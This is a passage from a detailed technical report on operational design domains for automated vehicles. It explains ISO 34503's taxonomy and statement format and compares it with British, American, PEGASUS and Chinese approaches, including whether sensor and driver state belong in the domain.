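One clause requires companies to state what they expect of others, and the next covers checking those expectations. Together they are the right kind of remedy for the undocumented assumptions at Veoneer. They could cover the assumption that there are no pedestrians on a motorway, which depends on fences and traffic law, not on the car. However, ISO's examples are mostly about people and organisations, so a company could follow them closely and never write down what it assumes about the road.

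The new document also separates the ODD from the place of use. In the 2024 draft, validation means showing that the vehicle is safe in its "intended environment", which, according to a note, need not be the same as the ODD. The intended environment seems very similar to the target operational domain in ISO 34503, but the draft doesn't define it separately, so a supplier who uses both documents has to work out whether the two terms mean the same thing.

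### The next revision

ISO decided to revise the specification about seven months after publishing it, long before the usual three-year review. It registered the new project on 1 December 2025 and now lists the 2025 edition as due for revision, although that edition is still on sale.

The plan is for another technical specification, not an International Standard. The registered scope matches the current one word for word, and the entry includes no reason for the revision. In June 2026 the project was still at the registration stage. The previous revision took almost three years from decision to publication, and at that pace the next edition would appear in late 2028.

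The registered scope also repeats the exemption for systems in development "prior to the publication of this document". If ISO keeps that wording, the exemption will extend to systems whose development began between April 2025 and the publication of the new edition.

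## How does ISO 34503 describe an operational design domain?

ISO 34503 describes an operational design domain using a taxonomy, which ISO/TS 5083 lacks, and a definition format. The taxonomy is a hierarchy of attributes such as road type and rainfall. The definition format is a set of rules for combining those attributes into statements about where a system may drive.

### From a British specification to an ISO standard

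The hierarchy comes mostly from Khastgir's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a free specification that the British Standards Institution (BSI) published as PAS 1883. The UK government sponsored it, and 17 organisations steered the work. They included the Met Office, a mapping agency, an insurer, a law firm, a county council and two developers of self-driving software, but no car manufacturer. (The 2019 white paper had the opposite gap, with no public authority.)

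PAS 1883 expressly left out the format of an ODD definition. ISO took over the hierarchy and added a clause on the format. It also made some quieter changes:

- **Who writes the ODD.** Khastgir wanted "stakeholders" to develop and agree it. ISO requires the system's developer to write it, and recommends comparing it with the stakeholders' requirements before deployment. That answers a question on which the Veoneer interviewees disagreed, at least on paper.
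- **How binding the list is.** In Khastgir's text, a road's type, lanes and signs "shall" follow the list. ISO keeps "shall" for the top of the hierarchy, but for these details it mostly uses "should at least", which in a standard is only a recommendation. Two companies could both conform and still use different lists of road types.
- **Units.** Khastgir's example of a speed limit that depends on rain was 70 mph in the dry and 40 mph in the wet. ISO has 70 km/h and 40 km/h.

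BSI then rewrote its own document to fit ISO 34503. The new edition, *Operational design domain* (2025), is a free guide to applying the standard, with more examples and explanation of the grammar of ODD statements. It also has extra attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, such as cyclists and pedestrians. BSI published it on 13 March 2025 and withdrew the 2020 edition twelve days later.

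The scope that BSI put out for consultation in *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* is slightly contradictory. It includes guidance on "format" but excludes "the format of the ODD definition". The three exclusions are the same as in 2020, so the one on format is probably a leftover.

The withdrawn edition is still useful because ISO's free preview stops partway through the description of roads, and the clauses on weather, light and traffic are only in the paid text. Khastgir's text covers all of them under nearly the same headings as ISO. ISO may have changed the details, but it also puts the limit for light rain at 2.5 mm an hour, and *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) includes Khastgir's next limit, 7.6 mm, in its diagram of ISO's taxonomy.

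### Scenery

The top level of the hierarchy consists of scenery elements, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery is everything with a fixed position, including objects whose state changes, such as traffic lights and drawbridges. ISO divides scenery into six groups. The contents of the last four rows of the table below come from Khastgir.

| Group | Contents |
|---|---|
| Zones | Geo-fenced areas, school zones, mobile work zones, ports, places where buildings or trees interfere with signals, whole regions or states |
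| Drivable area | Type of road, geometry, lanes, signs, edge, surface |
| Junctions | Roundabouts (five kinds, with or without signals) and intersections (five kinds) |
| Special structures | Bridges, tunnels, toll plazas, pedestrian crossings, rail crossings, automatic access control |
| Basic road structures | Buildings, street lights, bollards, vegetation |
| Temporary structures | Roadworks, detours, refuse collection, temporary signs |

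Under an unusual rule for zones, naming one includes everything inside it in the ODD unless the writer excludes it. This is convenient for a fenced port, where the developer can survey every metre, but risky for a large area. On a strict reading, a company that enters "Sweden" as its region, perhaps only to say which traffic laws apply, has included Swedish gravel roads and level crossings.

The drivable area is the most detailed group. ISO's road types are motorways, primary roads, radial roads, distributor roads, minor roads, slip roads, parking spaces and shared spaces. Since names vary between countries, anyone who uses these terms has to define them and explain how local names map to them. Motorways are high-traffic roads on which pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles "are prohibited". This describes the law, so it does not settle the Veoneer interviewees' question about pedestrians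 who are on the motorway anyway.

ISO 34503 describes road geometry in three planes. The horizontal plane covers straights and curves, the longitudinal plane covers slopes, and the transverse plane covers the road's cross-section, including whether it is divided. Lanes are described by their width, markings, type, direction of travel and speed limit. Markings can be clear, blurred, temporary or missing, which gives suppliers a standard way to state that their software needs clear markings.

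A condition can sometimes fit in more than one place in a fixed list. A central barrier could go under "divided", under "barriers on road edges" in the transverse plane, or, in Khastgir's version, under "solid barriers" as a type of road edge. A person would probably understand any of the three, but a search for systems that need a central barrier might check only one and miss systems described under the other two.

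The road surface is separate from the weather, so a limit on rainfall does not restrict driving on wet roads. Khastgir lists the surface's material, damage (cracks, potholes, ruts or swells) and condition, which may be icy, flooded, snowy, wet or contaminated with leaves, oil or mud.

### Environmental conditions

This branch covers weather, particles in the air, light and connectivity. Khastgir gives numbers for many of the conditions:

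| Condition | Classes |
|---|---|
| Rain | Light: under 2.5 mm/h; moderate: 2.5–7.6; heavy: 7.6–50; violent: 50–100; cloudburst: over 100 |
| Snow | Light: visibility over 1 km; moderate: 0.5–1 km; heavy: under 0.5 km |
| Wind | Thirteen classes on the Beaufort scale, from calm (up to 0.2 m/s) to hurricane force (32.7 m/s or more) |
| Light | Day: over 2,000 lux; night: under 1 lux; low ambient light: everything between |
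| Cloud | From clear (0–1 eighths of the sky) to overcast (8 eighths) |

The classes for rain, wind and cloud are optional, so one company's "moderate rain" can differ from another's. Giving a number is safer. The snow classes are compulsory, but they are based on visibility. Khastgir chose them because snowfall is hard to measure and because the snow that builds up on surfaces may matter more than the snowfall rate.

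Khastgir also requires anyone who gives a rainfall rate in millimetres an hour to state the time and area over which it was averaged, for example a minute at one rain gauge or one square of a weather radar image. Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so a car may encounter much heavier rain than the average.

This is true even of artificial rain. *REHEARSE-3D* (2025), a set of sensor recordings made in rain from sprinklers, reports measurements for every square metre of an outdoor test track set to 10 mm/h. The average matched the setting, but wind had spread the water unevenly, and the readings ranged from 8 to 14 mm/h. Beyond 80 metres they fell below 2 mm/h. If the spread were proportionally the same at lower rates, a track set to 2.5 mm/h would have patches of 2 and 3.5 mm/h, and a car could cross the limit for light rain several times in one test run.

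Particles include fog, dust, smoke, sea spray and volcanic ash. Khastgir suggests measuring fog by its "meteorological optical range", the distance over which the air reduces a beam from a standard lamp to 5% of its strength. This measure suits cameras, which use visible light, better than sensors that work at other wavelengths. Fog has no classes, so each company has to choose its own limit in metres.

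The standard's description of light includes the sun's height and whether it is in front of the car, behind it or to one side. Developers can therefore easily exclude low sun from an operational design domain, but they may forget to.

SAE's definition leaves open whether connectivity counts as an operating condition. ISO 34503 includes it, and defines it as satellite positioning and radio links to other vehicles and to the road. Mobile network coverage is therefore an ODD condition if the system needs it to drive safely. The standard does not include sensor cleanliness in the same way, and it covers conditions inside the vehicle in an annex.

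### Dynamic elements

The last branch covers things that move, which are traffic and the automated vehicle itself, called the "subject vehicle". For traffic, Khastgir lists density, volume, flow, the types of road user (including animals) and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. Parked cars also count as traffic. The subject vehicle's speed is an attribute of the ODD. A company may add fixed routes, or manoeuvres such as changing lanes.

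Including speed makes it possible to specify that a system may drive in rain if it slows down, which would otherwise need a separate document. Speed is still a slightly odd inclusion because, unlike rain, the vehicle controls it.

*A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) reduces ISO's categories to four (country, road users, road types, and light and weather) on the grounds that the full description is too detailed for comparing systems. The shorter list seems right for journalists and perhaps for a first conversation with a regulator, but it leaves out wind and temperature, so it would not be enough for a supplier.

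A list of conditions, however detailed, becomes an ODD only when a developer specifies which of them a particular system is designed for. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) calls "ODD taxonomy" a misnomer because the same attributes can describe any road, with or without an automated car on it.

### Turning attributes into statements

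The ISO 34503 format has three kinds of statement: inclusions, exclusions and conditionals. The detailed rules are in the paid part of the standard, but Khastgir gives examples in plain English. "We allow [motorways, radial roads, distributor roads]" is an inclusion, "We do not allow [minor roads]" is an exclusion, and "In rainfall we do not allow [motorways]" is a conditional.

Khastgir also shows the same ODD as a checklist, with "yes" or "no" beside each attribute. A checklist is easier to fill in but poorly suited to rules that link two attributes. ISO requires companies to define such links, as in its example of a system that may drive at 70 km/h in the dry and 40 km/h in rain.

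Information gets lost even in the published examples. One describes a real trial of automated vehicles at the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London. Its checklist permits snow and standing water in "small depths only", but the written version permits both without mentioning depth. The written version also allows rain "up to 10 mm/h" without the time or area that Khastgir's own rule requires. Another example allows a "radius of curvature" of less than 1/500 m, which is two millimetres. It presumably means a radius of at least 500 metres.

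ISO has several rules that should prevent such problems.

The writer of an ODD has to give an objective measurement for every attribute. A limit may include a duration, such as "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall". In the motorway example, this would settle how long it must rain before the car has left its ODD.

**Extensibility.** A company may add an attribute that the list lacks, with its own units if necessary. It has to put the attribute in the right place in the hierarchy, justify it and avoid conflicts with existing attributes. It may also add a level between two existing levels of the hierarchy. This is sensible, although a customer or regulator will have to learn every private addition.

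Companies may choose how detailed their ODD is, but if they list a broad attribute, they are responsible for everything under it. An ODD that allows "rainfall" without further detail includes every class of rainfall, including cloudbursts on Khastgir's scale. ISO gives the example of a system that can handle only light rain, whose ODD should specify light rain and the limit of 2.5 mm/h.

This last rule is probably the most useful one for the companies in the Veoneer study. It turns a vague ODD into a promise to handle a broad range of conditions, so a developer has a good reason to be specific instead of leaving the reader to guess. The incentive is weaker when a customer writes the ODD, as in ISO's example of a city council procuring a transport service, because the burden of broad wording would fall on the bidders.

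The rule applies only to an attribute's subdivisions. "Motorways" includes motorways with and without active traffic management, but not slip roads, which are a separate type. Whether slip roads are included depends on whether the definition mode is restrictive or permissive. ISO 34503 has a subclause on the mode, and a company may skip irrelevant attributes only as far as the format allows.

The mode also partly addresses the completeness problem. ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD argues that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, so an ODD can be complete only relative to a given list. Every attribute on that list must be either inside or outside the ODD, and a default for omissions guarantees this. This is much weaker than the completeness the Veoneer interviewees wanted, because the default also classifies attributes that nobody has considered.

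### What the standard leaves out

The scope of ISO 34503 excludes both requirements for monitoring the attributes and basic test procedures for them. ASAM's *ISO/AWI 34503*, which describes the project at an early stage, lists basic test procedures as part of the planned standard, but they had been dropped by the July 2022 draft. ISO does require a company to demonstrate test procedures for the attributes in its ODD, so each company has to find or invent its own. Two companies could both claim to cover rainfall of 2.5 mm/h after testing with very different sprinklers.

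The exclusion of monitoring is harder to interpret, because ISO 34503 has a subclause on monitoring that includes some requirements. Either the vehicle or a dispatcher must be able to compare the ODD with the current operational domain (COD). Developers must also define attributes so that the system can tell whether it is still inside the ODD. The exclusion presumably means that the standard does not prescribe sensors, accuracy or how often to check.

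Under the second requirement, an ODD with a rainfall limit that the car cannot detect, as in the Veoneer complaint, would not conform to ISO 34503. The developer would have to add a rain sensor, get the information from outside the vehicle (Khastgir mentions off-board sensors that send it to the vehicle), or replace the limit with something the car can detect.

Under ISO 34503, the system should also forecast its exit from the ODD early enough to hand over to the user, bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition or continue in a mode with lower performance. The standard gives no figure for how early that is.

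### The motorway sentence as a list of attributes

The manufacturer and the supplier who disagreed about "the system drives on motorways in good weather" could now replace that sentence with attributes. For example, they might agree on a motorway with a central barrier, daylight, no roadworks, rainfall of up to 2.5 mm/h, and a maximum speed of 100 km/h, reduced to 80 km/h when it rains.

| Condition | Place in the hierarchy | Kind of statement | Reading it rules out |
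|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway with a central barrier | Scenery: drivable area | Inclusion | Any fast road will do |
| No roadworks | Scenery: temporary structures | Exclusion | Roadworks are part of the motorway |
| Rainfall up to 2.5 mm/h | Environment: weather | Inclusion | Anything short of a storm is good weather; good weather means no rain |
| Daylight | Environment: illumination | Inclusion | The cameras must work at night |
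| Speed up to 100 km/h | Dynamic elements: subject vehicle | Inclusion | The system must work at any speed the car can reach |
| At most 80 km/h in rain | Link between rainfall and speed | Conditional | Rain makes no difference to how fast the car may drive |

The manufacturer has given up roadworks and night driving. The supplier can no longer train its software only on dry roads, because the ODD includes drizzle, though the car has to slow down for it.

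An operational design domain that includes "daylight" also includes low sun, because the attribute covers every height and position of the sun. The supplier's camera therefore has to cope with a sunset straight ahead as long as the light is above 2,000 lux. If it cannot, the supplier has to ask for a minimum sun height.

The six conditions are still far from a finished ODD, and the gaps depend on the mode. In restrictive mode, the ODD excludes all bridges because nobody listed them, and few motorways have no bridges. It also allows rain but excludes wet roads. In permissive mode, the ODD includes slip roads and toll plazas, but also thick fog, ice and heavy snow, because rain is the only weather that anyone limited. The companies intended neither result. They would have to go through the whole hierarchy to find omissions such as fog, which is tedious.

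A restrictive ODD would add at least bridges, wet surfaces, the permitted traffic density and the types of road user. The term "special structures" would cover the bridges, but also tunnels, toll plazas and rail crossings.

They would also need to state the direction of travel. The template that Skoglund and colleagues built from ISO's taxonomy has no default value for it, so anyone using the template to produce an ODD must choose left or right. The choice matters for the manufacturers in the Veoneer study, which were in Sweden, China and Japan, because traffic drives on the left in Japan and on the right in the other two countries.

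The condition "whenever it rains" needs a threshold, because even a few drops on the windscreen are rain, and the companies must also agree on how to average the measurement. The condition also allows the car to return to 100 km/h as soon as the rain stops, while the road is still just as wet. If the speed is reduced because braking distances are longer, the condition should refer to the wet surface instead of the rain. If it is reduced because drops and spray affect the camera, rain is the better choice. The companies can only choose correctly if the people who know the reason take part, and the format does not ensure that.

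### From the ODD to test scenarios

ISO requires companies to use the ODD as an input to ISO 34502, its framework for scenario-based safety evaluation. Testers take conditions from the ODD and add behaviours, including undesired ones, from a library.

The resulting scenario becomes more exact in four stages, which ISO calls functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a description in words, which for the motorway system might be "a van cuts in while it is raining lightly". The abstract version states this formally so that software can process it. The logical version adds ranges, for example rain of up to 2.5 mm/h, a speed of 60 to 80 km/h and a gap of 10 to 40 metres. The concrete version replaces each range with one value, such as 2 mm/h, 80 km/h and 15 metres, so that testers can run it.

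The ODD limits the ranges. It permits a speed of 100 km/h and it permits rain, but its conditional statement excludes the two together, so a test of the van at 100 km/h in the rain would be outside the ODD. With a checklist that had no conditionals, this would have counted as a normal test, and the system might have failed it without having any fault.

ISO 34502 distinguishes scenarios about perception, traffic and vehicle control, and one ODD can produce all three. On the example motorway, low sun behind a lorry would mainly test perception, the van would test the response to traffic, and hard braking on a wet bend would test vehicle control.

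In a test at the edge of the ODD, the rain would increase from 2 to 3 mm/h, and the system would have to respond at or before the limit. In a test outside the ODD, someone would try to switch the system on at night, and it should stay off.

Companies must then compare the full set of scenarios with the ODD to see what they have not tested. A supplier that trains perception software could make a similar check by labelling its images with the ODD's attributes, counting how many show a wet motorway in low sun, and collecting some if there are none. ISO asks for the comparison only for test scenarios, not for training data, and it does not say how much coverage is enough.

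Scenario libraries can become very large, so ISO suggests searching them by ODD attributes and by the behaviour labels of ASAM OpenLABEL, a standard for labelling driving data. Some of this shared vocabulary still depends on the old British text. In Gaia-X 4 PLC-AAD's *openlabel Classes*, a list of such labels, the whole definition of "Cycle lane" is "Refer to BSI PAS-1883 Section 5.2.3.4", and the entries for "Day", "Density of agents" and "Distributor roads" are similar. The clause numbers are those of the 2020 edition, so readers have to look up what the labels mean in a document that BSI has withdrawn.

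## Which other taxonomies are in use or pending, and where do they differ?

Companies can choose from several lists of operating conditions besides ISO 34503. Most cover the same subjects, such as roads, weather and traffic, but they serve different purposes. They also differ on whether a dirty camera or a drunk driver counts as an operating condition.

### Two American lists and a third in preparation

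The US road safety agency, NHTSA, published its checklist of operating conditions in September 2018, two years before the British taxonomy that ISO built on. The checklist appears in *A Framework for Automated Driving System Testable Cases and Scenarios* (Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka, 2018), written to help testers decide what to test. It has six top-level categories: physical infrastructure, operational constraints (such as speed limits and traffic), objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. It omits system failures, which Thorn and colleagues treat as a separate part of test design.

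The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium wrote its 2020 best practice mainly for explaining an ODD to others. The consortium had in mind only company-run fleets of level 4 vehicles, and it suggests that states and cities use the document as a template for questions to developers.

The consortium advises against starting from road types, which is where a user of ISO 34503 would probably start. American engineers sort roads into arterials, collectors and local roads, but they do so subjectively and inconsistently. The consortium therefore recommends four steps:

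1. Map the actual routes or area where the vehicles will drive.
2. Record what is there, such as junctions, school zones, local weather and mobile coverage.
3. Test the system on those roads to find out what it has to avoid.
4. Write a "narrative" of the permitted and excluded routes, times and conditions.

This suits a robotaxi company in one city, which can check every junction, but it is much harder for a manufacturer that sells a motorway feature to private buyers across a continent.

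The consortium also argues that outsiders cannot establish a vehicle's complete ODD by testing, and that authorities should not specify one beyond setting legal limits. ISO, by contrast, gives the example of a city council that writes an ODD into its tender.

The consortium's terms are meant for human readers. If an ODD permits "moderate rain", the vehicle does not have to measure rainfall. The phrase is a proxy for how much the conditions obscure the sensors' view and how that affects the whole system, and it gives customers a rough idea of when the service will run. But the consortium also wants ODDs to use terms that the system can identify or infer, with information from the fleet's control centre if necessary. A company that follows the best practice probably needs two descriptions, one for passengers and one for engineers.

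SAE International is preparing a more formal document, J3259, a taxonomy and definition of the ODD. SAE deliberately kept detail out of J3016, so J3259 is the obvious place for it. According to TRB's *SAE J3259*, an SAE manager was due to present the committee's progress and a draft framework in July 2022. Connected Automated Driving's *Taxonomy & Definitions for Operational Design Domain (ODD) for Driving Automation Systems* (2024) lists the document without an issue date. SAE does not seem to have issued it by December 2026.

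### The PEGASUS layers

PEGASUS was a German research project on how to test automated driving on motorways. Its layer model describes scenarios, not ODDs, but people use it for both. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, trace its history: Schuldt devised the original model, others added a fifth layer and then a sixth, and a follow-up project called VVM refined the result. The six layers are:

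1. The road network, with its signs and markings
2. Roadside structures, such as buildings and barriers
3. Temporary changes to the first two layers, such as roadworks
4. Moving objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians
5. Environmental conditions, such as weather and light
6. Digital information, such as radio messages between vehicles

*ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* (2023) describes ISO's split into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements as consistent with the five- and six-layer models. Scenery corresponds to layers 1 to 3 and dynamic elements to layer 4, but ISO puts connectivity under environmental conditions, whereas PEGASUS has a separate layer for it.

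The fourth layer also covers more than an ODD does, because it includes whole manoeuvres, such as the van cutting in. A company can therefore derive the rough outline of an ODD from a library of layered scenarios, but it cannot derive the scenarios from an ODD.

### China's national standard

China has a voluntary national standard, GB/T 45312-2025, which was published and took effect on 28 February 2025. The standard, *Intelligent and connected vehicles* (State Administration for Market Regulation, 2025), applies to cars, buses and lorries with automated driving systems. It covers the "operational design condition" (ODC), a broader term than ODD. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, an ODC consists of the ODD plus the state of the vehicle, the state of the driver and passengers, and any other necessary conditions.

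Some of the rules resemble ISO's. A company may add elements if they fit the hierarchy and do not conflict with it, and the description must be objective enough to build test scenarios from. But the Chinese standard is stricter about what the vehicle has to know. The system must be able to identify every element in its ODC continuously. Each element is either "allowed" or "not allowed", and both words have consequences for the system:

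- If an element is allowed, the system must identify it and carry on with the whole driving task.
- If it is not allowed, the system must identify it and respond with a reasonable control strategy, whether that means refusing to start or ending automated driving.

A literal reading would require a system that may drive on roads with leaves on them to recognise leaves. That seems excessive, since a system that copes with leaves has little reason to detect them. This reading is also nearly the opposite of the American consortium's view of "moderate rain".

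A draft standard by the China Road Traffic Safety Association (2025) on simulated tests of whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules lists GB/T 45312 as a normative reference. Anyone who applied the test standard would therefore also have to apply the relevant parts of GB/T 45312.

The unofficial English translation can be misleading. For example, it lists "congestion" under "road surface quality", where the word means bulges in the asphalt.

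### The same six conditions in five taxonomies

| Condition | Thorn and colleagues | Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium | PEGASUS layers | ISO 34503 | GB/T 45312 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Environmental conditions | Weather, three classes | Layer 5 | Environmental conditions, in mm/h | Environmental conditions |
| Road type | Physical infrastructure | Mapped routes instead of types | Layer 1 | Scenery, eight types | Four classes of urban road, five of highway |
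| Roadworks | Zones | Zones that change over time | Layer 3 | Scenery, temporary structures | At least temporary road edges |
| Connectivity | Separate category | Separate heading | Layer 6 | Environmental conditions | Probably included, as "V2V" (vehicle to vehicle) is a listed abbreviation |
| Driver state | Not included | Not included, as there is no driver | Not included | Not in the main hierarchy | Included |
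| Sensor condition | Not included | Not included | Not included | At most in an optional annex | Falls under vehicle state |

In the first four rows, the taxonomies differ mostly in how they group conditions. A company could translate between them with a conversion table, provided somebody checks the definitions, because the same word can cover different conditions in different taxonomies.

For example, the consortium's limits for light and moderate rain, 2.5 and 7.6 mm/h, match the British ones, but its heavy rain class has no upper limit, whereas Khastgir's taxonomy classes rain above 50 mm/h as violent. An ODD that permits "heavy rain" under the consortium's definition therefore also permits what Khastgir's taxonomy calls violent rain. The consortium also separates drizzle, with drops under half a millimetre, from rain. It notes that drivers can tell the two apart because drizzle smears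 on a dirty windscreen, whereas rain washes the dirt away.

The mismatch is worse for daylight. Khastgir's British classes define day as more than 2,000 lux, but the consortium gives about 1,075 lux as typical of an overcast day. If the company used the British class, the example motorway system, which may drive only in daylight, would be outside its ODD on an overcast afternoon, even though people would call it daytime.

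"Motorway" has no single equivalent in Chinese terms either. GB/T 45312 lists two kinds of fully access-controlled road, one under urban roads and one under highways, and the English translation uses "expressway" for both. The manufacturer and the supplier would have to decide whether their system is for one or both.

Some governments have lists of their own as well. France's transport ministry, for example, published ODD description elements through its directorate DGITM (2022).

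### Does the state of the vehicle and the driver belong in the ODD?

The last two rows of the table show a real disagreement. SAE's definition mentions only things outside the vehicle, such as weather, place and traffic, but the words "including, but not limited to" leave open whether the vehicle's own condition also counts. SAE's rules on fallback suggest that it doesn't. As Brettin and colleagues point out, SAE J3016 treats a system failure that affects performance and an exit from the ODD as separate triggers for a fallback. If a broken camera counted as an exit from the ODD, there would be little need for a separate failure trigger.

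ISO 34503 is ambiguous about whether internal aspects of the vehicle can be part of the ODD. The title of a two-page annex, "Operational design conditions (ODC): including vehicle internal aspects to the ODD", suggests that they can, but a note elsewhere in the standard refers to the annex for factors "apart from the ODD". The annex is informative, so a company can ignore it and still conform.

When a United Nations group was drafting rules for automated driving, China proposed a footnote to the definition of operational design domain (ODD). The footnote, recorded in Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*, would have limited the ODD to the environment outside the vehicle and allowed a separate term for the full set of conditions. The Chinese standard defines such a term.

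Most of the Veoneer interviewees, however, wanted the ODD itself to include sensor capability and driver behaviour. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Design of Operational Design Condition for Automated Driving System*, share their concern but propose replacing the ODD with the ODC.

There is a case for leaving the condition of the vehicle and driver out of an ODD. An ODD is useful partly because people can compare it with a place, and a road authority can describe a motorway's tunnels, fog and lane markings but not the lenses of the cars that will use it. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* defines the ODD as a subset of the operational domain, which consists of the physical surroundings, including weather and traffic. This definition excludes conditions such as a sleeping driver.

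Letting developers list "all sensors working" as an operating condition also risks circularity, because it comes close to letting them claim that the system is safe except when it fails.

Sun and colleagues argue that the vehicle's internal status is a key part of judging whether the system can operate safely, which is a reason to include it in ODD taxonomies. For example, braking distance on a wet road depends on the tyres as well as the surface, but almost no taxonomy covers tyres, although all cover the surface. For a supplier, conditions such as a clean lens are among the most important to agree with the manufacturer, and they are easily left unwritten if the official list has no place for them.

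The boundary is not clear-cut in any case. ISO counts the vehicle's own speed as an ODD attribute, and the United Kingdom asked for the same in the UN discussion. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* notes that the ODD changes with every change to the sensors. The limits of an ODD therefore always depend on the vehicle, even if its attributes describe only the road and environmental conditions.

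### What changes in a safety claim

Suppose the example motorway system is driving on a dry, bright day in February, and road salt covers half of the camera lens.

If the ODD covers only external conditions, a car with a dirty lens is still inside it. The manufacturer claims that the system is safe under these conditions, so it has to show that the risk from dirty lenses is acceptable. To do that, it has to estimate how often they occur, how quickly the system detects them and what the system does next.

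If the stated operating conditions include a clean lens, a car with a dirty lens is outside them. The manufacturer then claims only that the car recognises this and stops or hands over control, not that it can keep driving.

The evidence may be much the same in practice, because a well-designed system would detect and respond to the dirt in both cases. But if detection fails and the car crashes, then under the first claim the system failed in conditions the manufacturer had declared safe, while under the second the manufacturer can argue that the claim never covered a dirty lens.

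The choice also affects safety comparisons with human drivers. The goal in the 2019 industry white paper was for automated vehicles to beat the average human driver within the same ODD. If dirty lenses are outside the stated conditions, kilometres and crashes with dirty lenses are left out of the automated figures, while the human figures still include people driving with dirty windscreens.

The driver raises a similar problem at level 3, where the system relies on a person to take over. If the driver falls asleep, the road conditions have not changed, so the car is still inside an external ODD, but nobody is available to take over. The manufacturer must either make an awake driver an operating condition and monitor for it, or show what the car does when nobody responds. The problem mostly does not arise at level 4, which is probably why the American consortium could leave the driver out.

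The Chinese arrangement seems the best available. It keeps the ODD external, so road authorities can still use it, and lists conditions for the vehicle and its occupants separately, so suppliers can specify requirements such as a clean lens. The requirement to identify every condition also closes the loophole for undetected faults, at least on paper. Replacing the ODD altogether, as Sun and colleagues suggest, would make sense only if the external part remained separate. But the arrangement adds another abbreviation to a field where people already confuse ODD, OD and TOD. Chinese customers may also consider an ODD in ISO's form incomplete.

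### Shrinking the domain when something breaks

A third approach is to keep the specified ODD unchanged and calculate a smaller one while driving. Colwell, in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposes changing the vehicle's internal representation of its ODD according to what the system can currently do. In an example that Brettin and colleagues cite from this work, a sensor fault shortens the distance at which the car can detect objects. The car can keep driving, but only in a restricted part of its ODD. On the salty motorway, that might mean staying below 60 km/h. This avoids a simple choice between "inside" and "outside", but the developer has to work out in advance which conditions remain safe for each kind of fault, and the number of fault combinations grows quickly.

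Brettin and colleagues apply a related idea to remote driving. Suppose an automated car reaches roadworks outside its ODD and asks a remote operator to steer it through. If the radio link fails halfway, the operator cannot control the car, and the automated system is in conditions it was not designed for. Adding "good mobile coverage" to the ODD does not solve this, because coverage depends on masts and network traffic that the manufacturer does not control. Braking in a straight line could also be unsafe on an urban road with another vehicle close behind, according to an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers.

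One proposal would allow remote driving only where the vehicle can still bring itself to an acceptable stop without the link, using a dedicated system if necessary. The boundary then depends on the vehicle's capability, but it can still be drawn on a map.

### Mines, trains and ships

Developers of other machines have started to borrow these taxonomies. *A Context-Specific Operational Design Domain for Underground Mining (ODD-UM)* (Castellanos-Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues, 2022) adapts the 2020 British taxonomy for autonomous mining machines. The safety standard for such machines, ISO 17757, requires companies to consider the operating environment but does not explain how to describe it. The paper takes hazards from the standard and turns them into attributes.

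The three top-level categories survived, but much below them changed. Rain hardly matters underground except near the entrance, although it can still flood the tunnels. The additions include:

- **Scenery:** access barriers, loading and dumping areas, emergency exits, and meeting zones, because many mines have a single lane for both directions
- **Environmental conditions:** electricity supply, ventilation, and radio contact with the supervisor system
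- **Dynamic elements:** the maximum size of the machine and its load, which could hit the roof or the power cables, and a warning light that flashes green in manual mode and blue in autonomous mode

Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues say that more detailed information about the machines belongs in other documents. They therefore side with those who limit operating conditions to the surroundings, though the warning light is hard to classify that way. They tested the taxonomy as a checklist with data from the mining industry, which shows that companies can fill it in, but not that it catches hazards they would otherwise have missed.

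In work reviewed by Brettin and colleagues, Tonk and colleagues applied the idea of a restricted ODD to remotely driven trains. In shipping, Rødseth and colleagues use the term "operational envelope" for a description that starts from the ODD and adds the capabilities of the human operators and the fallbacks. People on board or ashore can share the work with a ship's automation for a whole voyage, so there is more reason to include them in the description than there is for a driverless taxi.

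## Can an operational design domain be exchanged and checked by machine?

A supplier with thousands of recorded drives will want software to sort them by whether they fall inside its ODD. A car also has to compare its surroundings with the ODD continuously while it drives. Both tasks require an ODD that a program can interpret without human help.

### Why a shared list of attributes is not enough

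Suppose two engineers follow ISO 34503. One writes "rainfall up to 2.5 mm/h" in a text document, and the other enters "Rain: light (max. 2.5)" in a spreadsheet. A person can see that the two entries agree, but to compare such entries a program would need the same name for rainfall, the unit in the same place, and fixed symbols for "up to", "not" and "if".

Skoglund and colleagues complain that ISO 34503 and the American checklist of 2018 rely on natural language and offer no standard way of exchanging an ODD, so engineers struggle to connect them to automated test tools. This reflects the documents' purpose more than a mistake. ASAM describes ISO 34503 as a format for human users, and its own standard, OpenODD, as readable by people but mainly for computers.

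The hierarchy also causes problems. Software can reason with a hierarchy if every entry is a kind of whatever is above it. An ODD that excludes junctions then also excludes roundabouts, because a roundabout is a kind of junction. But ISO's "drivable area" contains signs and lanes alongside the types of road, and a sign is not a kind of drivable area. In its concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM notes that in most taxonomies the relation between parent and child varies between branches and is not formally stated.

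As a remedy, the concept paper proposes two hierarchies, and in both a child is always a type of its parent. One contains attributes, such as rain, which are either part of the ODD or not. The other contains parameters, such as rainfall rate or droplet size, each of which belongs to an attribute and has a number and a unit.

The concept paper compares an ODD to a database query on a table with a row for every possible driving situation. The ODD selects the rows that meet its conditions, and all other rows are outside it.

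### From the concept paper to version 1.0.0

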